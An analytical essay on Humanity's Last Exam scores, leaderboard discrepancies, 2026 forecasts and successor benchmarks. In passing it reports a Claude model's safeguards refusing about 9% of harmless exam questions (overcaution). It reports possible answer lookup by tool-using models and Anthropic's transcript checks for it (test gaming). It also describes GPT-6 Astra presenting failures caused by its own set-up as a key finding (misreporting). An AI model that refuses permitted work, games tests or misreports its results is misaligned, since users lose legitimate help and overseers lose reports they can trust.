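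That estimate is probably near the top of the plausible range. In February, tools added 13 points to Claude Opus 4.6's score and 16 to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and a gain of 16 would put Fable 5.2 at only 58% without tools. Two of the three recent gains also come from comparing results from different testers on slightly different sets of questions. Still, the estimate is more useful than ignoring the 74.2% as evidence of the model's own knowledge, or treating Scale AI's 54.8% as the highest score any model could get.

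### Why the leaderboards disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from testers running different models. Scale AI was still adding models in late November, when its leaderboard marked Claude Sonnet 5.5 as new. But Artificial Analysis had measured two models near 55% by August, and Scale's leaderboard has only one score above 47%. At least one of those two models must be missing from it, unless one would score about eight points lower under Scale's procedure.

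Access to tools makes the next largest difference. The site There's An AI For That lists Meta's Muse Spark at 42.8%, while LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed it at 58.4% in May, presumably with tools. LLM Stats ranked that score alongside scores without tools. In its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, Zoom complains that the official board leaves tools out and that other boards mix the full exam with its text-only part. Zoom adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would all give a wrong answer if asked for the current record. The complaint is fair, though Zoom had its own high-scoring system to promote.

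Artificial Analysis runs only the 2,158 text-only questions, leaving out the other 342. A single board can also mix scores from the text-only and full sets. One of the lower entries on Scale's board, 24.37% ± 1.81, is not a possible score on 2,500 questions, but both the score and the margin fit 526 right answers out of 2,158. The second-placed entry's score of 46.50% is also impossible on 2,500 questions, and its margin of ±2.00 suggests about 2,390. Scale seems to have left out some 110 questions, perhaps because the model gave no usable answer. If those counted as wrong, the score would be about 44.4% and the model would drop from second place to fifth.

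Refusals can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity that sometimes block harmless exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model refused 9% of the exam's questions in independent testing and scored 53%. If refusals were counted as wrong answers, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered. Artificial Analysis' 55.5% is for a set-up in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the questions Fable 5 refuses.

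This matters for the forecast because a model that refuses 9% of the questions can score at most 91%. Anthropic now sends many blocked queries to one of its Opus models, which removes the hard limit but means a weaker model answers some of the biology questions. Anthropic's 74.2% score for Fable 5.2 was measured with the safeguards on, so the underlying model may score a little higher without them.

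Reasoning settings make less difference at the top of their range. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 at 54.9% on its maximum setting and 54.4% on the one below. The gap between a low and a high setting can be much larger, so a leaderboard that doesn't use the highest setting may still understate a model's performance.

The judges differ too. Scale uses OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for Mythos Preview, and Artificial Analysis uses a language model that compares each answer with the key and allows a small margin on numbers. None of the three publishes a comparison of judges on the same answers. The choice of judge probably has a small effect, since most answers are short, but a lenient judge could add a point or so. It is awkward for a developer's model to grade its successor, though the judge only has to match each answer to the key.

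When a model can use tools, testers must also stop it from looking up the answers. Anthropic blocked Mythos Preview from searching or opening sites known to discuss the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged cases where the model seemed to have found an answer, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. This is stricter than blocking only Hugging Face, where Han and colleagues had found copies of the exam. The model can lose a point it deserved if it had already solved the question. These checks can't catch an answer that the model learned in training. LLM Reference has no record of how Moonshot ran its test, so the 70.0% and the 74.2% may not be strictly comparable.

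### The projections for November 2026

The straight line from January 2025 projected a score of about 72% without tools for November 2026, and the S-curve projected about 80%. Scale AI's 54.8% is 17 points below the line and 25 below the curve. It is roughly what the curve projected for April.

If Scale had tested every leading model, both projections would clearly have failed. Because strong models are missing, the board's top score is only a minimum for what AI can do. The estimate of 66% for Fable 5.2 is a better test, though it is also six points below the line and 14 below the curve. If that estimate is right, the straight line was still reasonably accurate, and so was the cautious S-curve starting from o3, which projected about 71%.

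A Gemini 4 model or GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored higher, but this seems unlikely because Fable 5.2 leads both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon by at least eight points on HLE-Diamond, the refined question set from the exam's makers. So the S-curve from January 2025 was very probably too optimistic, and the straight line may have been slightly too optimistic.

The projections for scores with tools were more accurate. Projecting from Claude Opus 4.6's 53.1% at the previous year's rate of 0.095 log-odds a month gives about 73% for November 2026, and the actual score was 74.2%. The faster rate, calculated from scores without tools, would have given about 84%.

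### Did progress slow down?

Scores with tools suggest that progress did not slow, at least over the whole period. From February to November 2026 they rose by about 0.104 log-odds a month, slightly faster than in the year before. But more than half of the nine-month gain came in April, and most of the rest came after the start of September. Scores plateaued in the months between, with the record rising by less than one point from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1.

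The safeguards may explain some of that plateau. If Fable 5 was right on 58% of the questions it answered, it was slightly better than Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without tools, and its refusals hid the difference. But the difference is small and the two figures come from different testers, so progress probably also slowed somewhat in the summer.

How much progress without tools has slowed depends on the estimate for Fable 5.2. If the estimate of 66% is right, the gain since February would be 0.092 log-odds a month, about half the earlier rate of 0.175. Scale AI's top score gives only 0.040 a month. But the earlier rate is suspect because it is measured from the launch scores, which were artificially low. Measured from o3 in April 2025, the earlier rate was 0.120 a month, which makes the slowdown look much milder.

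### Are scores nearing the noise ceiling?

Errors in the answer key cannot explain why scores without tools are only in the fifties and sixties. The makers' estimate of errors implies a ceiling of 85%. An S-curve that levels off there still gives about 73% for November 2026, which is far above Scale's top score and clearly above the estimate for Fable 5.2.

Errors in the answer key matter more when models use tools. If a model never matches a wrong answer in the key, questions with a faulty key would make up a third of those marked wrong at a score of 54.8%, and 58% at a score of 74.2%. Fable 5.2 would then have only about 11 points left to gain by answering better, so scores should rise more slowly even if models improve as fast as before.

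The lowest estimate of the ceiling, 74%, now looks too low. It came from treating every correction by Alibaba's team as a lost point. Fable 5.2 has just scored 74.2%, so if the estimate were right, the model would have answered every sound question correctly. That is very hard to believe of a model that gained almost nine points on its predecessor in ten weeks and shows no sign of levelling off. More likely, many of the corrected questions can still be answered in a way that matches the original key. The model may instead have learned part of the old key, which the score alone can't rule out.

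### Have developers stopped aiming at the exam?

OpenAI's best published score on Humanity's Last Exam seems not to have changed between spring and September. LLM Stats listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2% in May, and OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the new model the same score with tools. That is at least six points below each of the three Claude models on the page. The page gives no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model.

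OpenAI's models improved a great deal on other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI discusses both results at the top of its announcement but lists the Humanity's Last Exam score only in a table near the end. If OpenAI had cared much about the exam, it would probably have waited for a better score or found a way to get one.

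GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score makes its 57.2% on the exam more puzzling. Mathematics is 41% of the exam. If 15% of the mathematics answers in the key are wrong and the model got every other mathematics question right, it would have earned 35 points from mathematics and got only 38% of everything else. The FrontierMath score makes it likely that much of the remaining difficulty is in other subjects, where specialised facts matter more and training on problems that a computer can check helps less. It doesn't prove that the model can solve all the exam's mathematics.

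Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It still publishes the score, and Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points higher than Fable 5.1. But most of the other tests in its table measure long practical tasks, such as programming, running business software and research, and the gains on those tests were often larger. On a robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. The rise on the exam could well be a by-product of a better model, as one would expect from Olszewska's condition when nobody treats the exam as "the only thing in life".

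Testers also have less use for the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, now lists the exam under "legacy" evaluations, and HLE-Diamond has replaced it in the company's main index. Developers still have a reason to do well on questions of this kind, because HLE-Diamond counts for a tenth of that index. They have less reason to run the original 2,500 questions without tools and publish the result, which the strictest reading of Zhang's forecast requires. That weaker incentive, more than any limit on what the models can do, may leave the forecast without a clean test in March.

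### Confidence in wrong answers, again

Calibration has improved in one case and barely changed in another. The top model on Scale AI's leaderboard has a calibration error of 39%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, although its accuracy is ten percentage points higher. At the same level of confidence, higher accuracy should have reduced the error, so the new leader is probably more confident overall than GPT-5.4 Pro.

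The model that scored 46.50% has a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard and the first below the 34% that o3 achieved in April 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same accuracy but a calibration error of 51%. The first model's average stated confidence can't have been above about 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's could have been as high as 97%. So the first model's stated confidence could give users a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's could give very little. Scale gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

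### The forecast on 6 December 2026

No published score meets the forecast under any interpretation, and nearly four months remain. The next table shows how many points a month the best score would need to gain between 6 December and 30 March 2027 to meet it.

| Reading | Best score now | To reach 90% | To reach 95% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools, Scale AI's board | 54.8% | 9.4 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
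| Without tools, estimate for Fable 5.2 | about 66% | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| With tools | 74.2% | 4.2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |

For comparison, the straight line in the previous section rose by 2.9 points a month, and the best score with tools has risen by about 2.3 a month since February. For the forecast to come true on the strict reading, scores without tools would therefore have to rise at least twice as fast as the earlier pace, or more than three times as fast by Scale's board. The first part of Zhang's range, "months", has already turned out wrong unless it is taken to cover most of the year.

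A score of 90% with tools is the only version of the forecast that could still come true without a great surprise. Between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the best score rose by about 3.8 points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches 90% in mid-March, but an S-curve through the same scores reaches only 87% by the deadline. Both projections assume that the fastest stretch of progress since April will continue for another four months and that errors in the answer key won't limit scores.

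## September 2026: revised versions of the exam and tests meant to follow it

In September 2026 the exam's makers published two revised versions. The Center for AI Safety released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated version, on 17 September. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, followed on 22 September. The best score on the original exam was then about 66% with tools, which was below the noise ceiling. However, faulty questions already made up a large share of those that models got wrong.

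### HLE-Rolling

The September date applies to only one edition, since *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* had already described HLE-Rolling in January. According to Scale Labs, the makers spent the past year cleaning it up with internal checks and feedback from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. They want to give researchers a version to switch to smoothly once the best models reach the noise ceiling on the original.

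These two changes push scores in opposite directions. Correcting the answer key raises scores because right answers once marked wrong now count. Replacing easy questions lowers them, and the effect can be large. Artificial Analysis (2026) made a similar change to CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it had also solved the 30 dropped questions, its score on the full set would have been 84%. A model could therefore improve between two editions of HLE-Rolling and still get the same score. To measure progress, a tester has to name the edition and run older models on it too.

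The replacement also makes some private questions public, so they can no longer help to reveal contamination. Moving the harder ones makes the remaining private set easier on average. A model that had memorised some public answers might then score as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and comparing the scores would not reveal the memorisation. The makers' second held-out set may make up for this.

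The replacements could also introduce new errors. If the makers pick questions because models fail them, those with a wrong answer key are more likely to get in, as they were in 2024. The year of expert checking should help if it covered the new questions as carefully as the old ones.

### HLE-Diamond

HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis ran it without tools and published the first four scores below on 27 October. The other scores are for models released in November.

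| Model | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 72.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 71.3% | – | – |

The split shows that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra do equally well on reasoning and that both do much worse on knowledge. This fits the earlier suspicion that GPT-6 Astra's low score on the original exam came mostly from questions about specialised facts outside mathematics.

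A smaller exam gives less precise scores. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way for Fable 5.2 and 2.8 for the next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead, and the other two are tied.

The scores also loosely limit how many errors can remain. Fable 5.2 got 802 questions right, so at most 198 can have a wrong answer key, unless the model gave some of the same wrong answers as the key. If errors cap scores on the reasoning half, the cap is probably above the 78% that models from two rival companies both scored. A model with 78% on reasoning would need over 82% on knowledge to match Fable 5.2's total, and Opus 5.5's knowledge score was 24 points lower than that.

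Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 on HLE-Diamond is suspiciously large, since its lead on the original exam with tools was 8.6 points. Removing faulty questions widens the gaps between models, but if 15% of the original answer key is wrong, this gap would grow only to about 10 points. It is more likely that the two scores were measured differently, perhaps with different access to tools or different treatment of refusals, so I would not use them to estimate how fast scores on HLE-Diamond are rising.

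### Why a score on a cleaned exam can't continue the old series

If 15% of an exam's answer key is wrong and a model answers 60% of the other questions correctly, it scores 51%, or slightly more if it matches some of the wrong answers. Removing the faulty questions raises its score to 60%. Alibaba's repairs had a similar effect on real models, whose scores rose without further training.

The scores also depend on the mix of questions. If 70% of HLE-Diamond's questions tested reasoning instead of 50%, Opus 5.5's score would rise to 72% and GPT-6 Astra's to nearly 70%, and the gap between them would shrink from four points to 2.4.

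The results of four models tested on both exams show that no simple correction converts scores on one into scores on the other. The first column gives the developers' own scores with tools.

| Model | Original exam, with tools | HLE-Diamond, without tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64% | +7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 68% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 60% | −6 |
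| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 37% | −33 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of the four on the original exam but by far the lowest on HLE-Diamond. Much of its original score must have depended on tools. It is unclear from these figures whether it used them to do research or to find copies of the answers.

Researchers who switch to a cleaned set also tend to make their own adjustments. *ODSA* (2026), a paper on getting better answers by using more computation, notes the errors in the original exam and takes its questions from the 668 that Alibaba's experts had accepted unchanged. The researchers left out questions with images, which reduced the pool to 575, and drew 50 from the rest. They also used a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With 50 questions, the margin of error around a mid-range score is about 14 points. A sample that size may be enough to show a large difference between two methods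 on the same questions, but the result isn't useful for tracking the exam's record score.

### The original exam on the legacy list

Artificial Analysis decided to move the original exam to its legacy list and use HLE-Diamond instead, although models had not maxed out the original in its tests. The best score the company had measured by August was 55.5%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on 4 September because models had saturated it, and added tests of office work and of reasoning over long documents. It looked for a cleaner set of the same kind of question only for Humanity's Last Exam, which suggests that it still found hard academic questions useful but no longer wanted that exam's particular set.

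Artificial Analysis's legacy list includes old mathematics tests, but also earlier versions of CritPt, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, which have newer versions in the main index. Humanity's Last Exam belongs with these earlier versions, so its place on the list is not evidence that Zhang's forecast is coming true.

HLE-Diamond doesn't solve the problem of leaked answers. Artificial Analysis says 60% of its new index now relies on private questions or withheld answers, but its table lists HLE-Diamond as public, so a developer could still train on the answers.

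Artificial Analysis also uses the original exam's text-only multiple-choice questions in a separate index of how well models make decisions. It adds an option to decline, which makes it possible to distinguish models that decline questions they can't answer from those that guess.

### Questions that nobody has answered

Zhang had a more radical successor in mind. According to Aliyeva, he said that once models reach 100%, test makers will need questions for which even human experts have no ready answer. Such an exam can't have an answer key, so test makers would have to find another way to mark it.

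This is easiest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computing power, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. Epoch AI's collection of open mathematics problems relies on this difference, since a program can check a proposed solution even though no mathematician has found one.

Proofs can work in a similar way. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but they don't have to follow a proof that may run to thousands of lines. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two such results from 2026. One is formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a Lean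 version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. AI can evidently contribute to questions that experts had failed to answer, so Zhang's idea is practical, at least for mathematics.

Most of the exam's other subjects have no such checker. If nobody knew how many tendons the hummingbird's tail bone supports, someone would have to dissect a hummingbird to find out. Experts can examine a proposed answer in history or biology, but that takes time, and they may disagree.

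UQ, a project that Stanford researchers launched in August 2025, uses AI to reduce the experts' work. Its 500 questions had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. AI validators check each proposed answer for mistakes, and people examine the answers that pass. The researchers hope that a model can often spot a bad answer to a question it couldn't have answered itself. At launch, the best model's answers passed the validators on 15% of the questions, and human checkers had confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

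A pass rate like this measures how many answers the validators accept, not how many are correct. Suppose a model answers 25 of 500 open questions correctly, and the validators accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. They accept about 22 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so the pass rate is 14%, but more than two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. Requiring several validators to agree helps only if they make different mistakes. When correct answers are rare, human experts still have to do the final marking.

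Full marks would also lose their meaning on a test of open questions. Some of the questions may have no answer, or none that anyone can confirm, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Once a model solves a question and the solution is published, later models can look it up. Such a test works better as a running count of solved problems than as a way to rank models by percentage.

### Agents' Last Exam

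Another way to make a harder test is to set much longer tasks that still have known answers. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's strong test results have not led to economically meaningful use in many professions. They blame this largely on the tests, which rarely measure sustained performance on real, valuable work. Their test is for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

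Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, lead the test, working with Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* explains that each task starts as a real project that a specialist has already completed. The team adapts the project so that a program can mark the result without a human or AI judge. This makes the marking consistent but restricts the test to work whose quality a program can measure. A persuasive report or a sensible compromise with a client would be hard to include.

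The collection has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 branches of industry, with a target of 5,000. Of the current tasks, 147 are public. In the early results, the best agent passed 26% of the tasks. On the hardest tier, agents passed an average of 2.6%, though Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a summary of a talk by two of the researchers, puts that average below 1%.

Scores have since risen. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard has these results for models from the autumn:

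| Model | Tasks passed | Score | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% | $1,340 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5% | $318 |

The second column of percentages presumably gives partial credit. If so, the agents often complete much of a task without meeting every requirement. An employer might find a partly correct spreadsheet useful or might have to redo it, so the practical value of the work probably lies between the two figures.

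With around 150 tasks, the margin of error is nearly eight points, so the three models are statistically tied. GPT-6 Sol cost less than a quarter as much as Opus 5.5. Results on Humanity's Last Exam are normally reported without costs, but costs matter for paid work, where an agent that does slightly worse at a quarter of the price may be the better choice.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose industries by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They say AI's effects are very uneven, so a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their rival test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

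They are promoting their own product, but the point is reasonable if the aim is to find where an expensive model is worth paying for. It is less persuasive if the aim is to test the claim that AI will soon do almost every job, because leaving out the fields where AI is least useful would bias the answer.

### A test of easy questions

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, a test of things people find simple. It has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related ones. For example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

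The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to succeed on all four prompts in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all four right only 89% of the time. Errors add up the same way in real work, where one misread figure can spoil a long task. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Extra reasoning greatly raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but it helped much less with visual perception than with text, so it may do little to reduce these mistakes.

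## What a near-perfect score would show

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the exam's makers, states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, which have one short answer that somebody can check. High accuracy would not alone suggest that a model could do research on its own or that it was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.

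Some reporting overstated this disclaimer. According to Live Science, the makers "categorically" state that a high score is in no way indicative of AGI. The makers wrote that a high score "alone" would not indicate AGI, which leaves room for it to count as one piece of evidence among several. They also wrote in the paper's introduction that high performance would "suggest" expert-level capabilities, but in the discussion that it would "demonstrate" them. "Suggest" seems safer, because developers have had the questions and answers since January 2025 and a score well above the noise ceiling would be a sign of contamination.

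The makers add that high accuracy would show "cutting-edge scientific knowledge". This becomes less true every month, because the public questions have not changed since April 2025. A model that maxed them out in March 2027 would show that it knew the cutting edge of two years earlier.

### How well would a person do?

"Expert-level" implies a comparison with experts, but the main text of the Nature paper gives no human score. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields but names no source. That figure is hard to reconcile with the makers' estimate of errors in the answer key, which would limit even a perfect candidate to about 85%.

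The makers' audits come closest to measuring how experts would score. The students who took part agreed with the key on about 85% of the questions, and the expert reviewers in biology, chemistry and health on about 82%. These people had time, could discuss the questions with colleagues, and had a chance to hear from the question's author. Someone taking the exam without those advantages would probably do worse, even in a familiar subject. A model that scored 95% would therefore match the key more often than the specialists who checked it, so it would be odd to call that score expert level.

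Any one person would do far worse on the whole exam. A mathematician who could answer 85% of the mathematics questions, a generous assumption because the questions range over the entire subject, would get 35% from them. If multiple-choice questions are spread evenly across subjects, guessing at the rest would add at most three points, for a total of 38%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46% three months later. On this rough estimate, the best models could already outscore any one person before Zhang made his forecast.

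### "Universal expert"

Only a large panel of specialists, each answering questions in one field, could rival an AI with a near-perfect score. The press presumably meant this by "universal expert", a phrase which overstates what the exam could establish, even about short factual questions.

Engineering makes up 4% of the exam, so a model could get every engineering question wrong and still score 96%. That is unlikely, because a model strong in physics and mathematics is rarely that weak in engineering, but models do perform unevenly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 20 points higher on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond than on the knowledge half. Anyone who wanted to call a model a universal expert would need its score in each subject.

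Even those scores would be thin, since the average subject has fewer than 25 questions. Suppose a model answers all 25 questions in some subject correctly, and let *q* be its true chance of failing a question of that kind. The probability of a perfect run is

(1 − *q*)²⁵,

which is still 5% when *q* is 11%. A perfect result is therefore compatible with a model that fails one such question in nine. The same calculation for the roughly 1,025 mathematics questions gives a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The exam could tell us a good deal about a model's mathematics and very little about its Biblical Hebrew.

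*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes current models better. Ethan Mollick, who writes about how people use AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. This is a narrow definition of AGI, since it leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. His answer was "almost". The model often worked at an expert's level but fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

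Mollick also thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer involve simple errors or invented facts. If so, they are also harder to find with an exam like this one. A short-answer test is good at catching wrong facts and calculation mistakes, so a near-perfect score would mainly be evidence that a model no longer makes those errors.

### Objections to static tests

In a University of Sydney commentary, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject judging AI by tests made for people. They compare Humanity's Last Exam with the bar exam. A person who passes the bar will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. In their view, a model's pass shows that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions but is no evidence that it can counsel a nervous client. They liken judging AI this way to concluding that a calculator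 understands mathematics because it is fast.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who once headed the main US scholarly society for AI, objects to static tests in particular. He thinks what matters about humanity is its ability to evolve and to take on questions that nobody could previously have imagined. A fixed list of questions with known answers can't measure that ability. Tung Nguyen, the Texas A&M contributor, similarly worried about treating good marks as evidence of understanding.

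Riemer and Peter argue that a model that aces the exam might still struggle with the task a particular user needs done, and the evidence from 2026 supports this well. They also make a stronger claim, that for AI a test measures only performance on the test itself. This is much harder to defend, because models that do better on the exam have mostly done better on other tests too, including some made of practical work. Even a mediocre predictor can be useful, and preparing for a test doesn't set AI apart, since law students also cram for the bar exam.

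Part of their argument is about whether a machine really understands anything, which no exam score could settle. But a government that wants to know whether a model can give dangerous advice doesn't need to settle it, and neither does an employer who wants correct answers.

Live Science quotes Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist at the University of Delaware who contributed a question, as calling a good score a necessary but not sufficient condition for true intelligence in machines. He is right that it isn't sufficient, but it doesn't seem necessary, because no human being could get a good score either. Perhaps he meant the condition to apply only to machines that people compare with all human experts at once. Even then, the events of November 2026 make it hard to see the exam as something AI had to do well on before it could do important intellectual work.

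### AI proved the Riemann hypothesis first

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. At the time of the release, the best published score on Humanity's Last Exam was 74.2%, with tools.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

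The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, their shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, with no definitions changed. Several proof checkers then accepted the result, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept a false result. One of those two took three minutes and fifteen seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026).

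The same article counts three of the seven Millennium Prize problems as solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture without AI in the early 2000s. The other two it counts are the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI had a part in both.

AI could do this while the best models still missed a quarter of the exam because the two tasks reward different things. The exam allows one attempt at each of 2,500 questions and covers subjects as different as hummingbird tendons and number theory. A researcher can try the same problem repeatedly, and only one attempt has to succeed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem each time it tries. It would score 1% on an exam made of such problems. But if it makes 300 independent attempts at one of them, and a program such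 as Lean can recognise a correct solution, it has a 95% chance of solving it.

Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises, so it was not a lottery of that sort. The makers' disclaimer was about autonomous research, and although the proof shows that Claude is a very powerful tool for a mathematician who steers it, it doesn't show that the model could have managed alone. The same report contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those come much closer to autonomy, at least once somebody has chosen the problem.

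Outside mathematics, there was less sign of autonomous research in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results from Epoch AI's test of this ability. The models had to discover a machine-learning technique that worked as well as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model in training teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. This is a single comparison, and the chosen technique may have been unusually hard to match. Even so, it is better evidence about autonomous research than any score on Humanity's Last Exam could be.

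Half of Kambhampati's objection still holds. AI can evidently take on questions whose answers nobody knew, so the exam's failure to measure that ability is no reason to think models lack it. But Riemann posed the question, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was important. Neither the exam nor the proof shows whether a model can come up with a new question worth 167 years of effort.

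### Right once and right every time

A near-perfect score would also not show how reliable a model is. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, the top five models averaged 85.8% when every attempt in a family of four related prompts had to succeed. Kelly and colleagues found that the same five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so the models could do every task but didn't do so every time.

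The best of the five scored 92.4% on the strict measure, and the worst scored 80.5%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A prompt could start a family of prompts only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers then kept the prompts on which a failure would look absurd. Humanity's Last Exam used the same kind of filter, but here it was applied to easy questions. Because the filter selects for embarrassing mistakes, the result shows that such mistakes persist but not how common they are. It still counts against Mollick's remark that the gaps are no longer about simple errors.

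The usual score on Humanity's Last Exam comes from one attempt per question, so it doesn't show how consistently a model answers each question. One model could score 95% by always answering the same 95% of questions correctly, and another by having a 95% chance of getting each question right. If a tester asked each question four times and required four right answers, the first model would still score 95%, but the second would score about 81%. A user could catch many of the second model's mistakes by asking again, while the first model would repeat its mistakes.

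### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn against taking this to mean that automation is two-thirds complete, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. An editor would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

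In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them. Humanity's Last Exam can't test for this kind of mistake, because its questions have known answers and somebody else is supposed to have set the problems up correctly already.

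Kelly Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The next table compares the results of both rounds with the exam scores given earlier.

| Model | Original exam, with tools | HLE-Diamond | Epoch's work tasks |
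|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 72.2% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 80.2% | about 82% |

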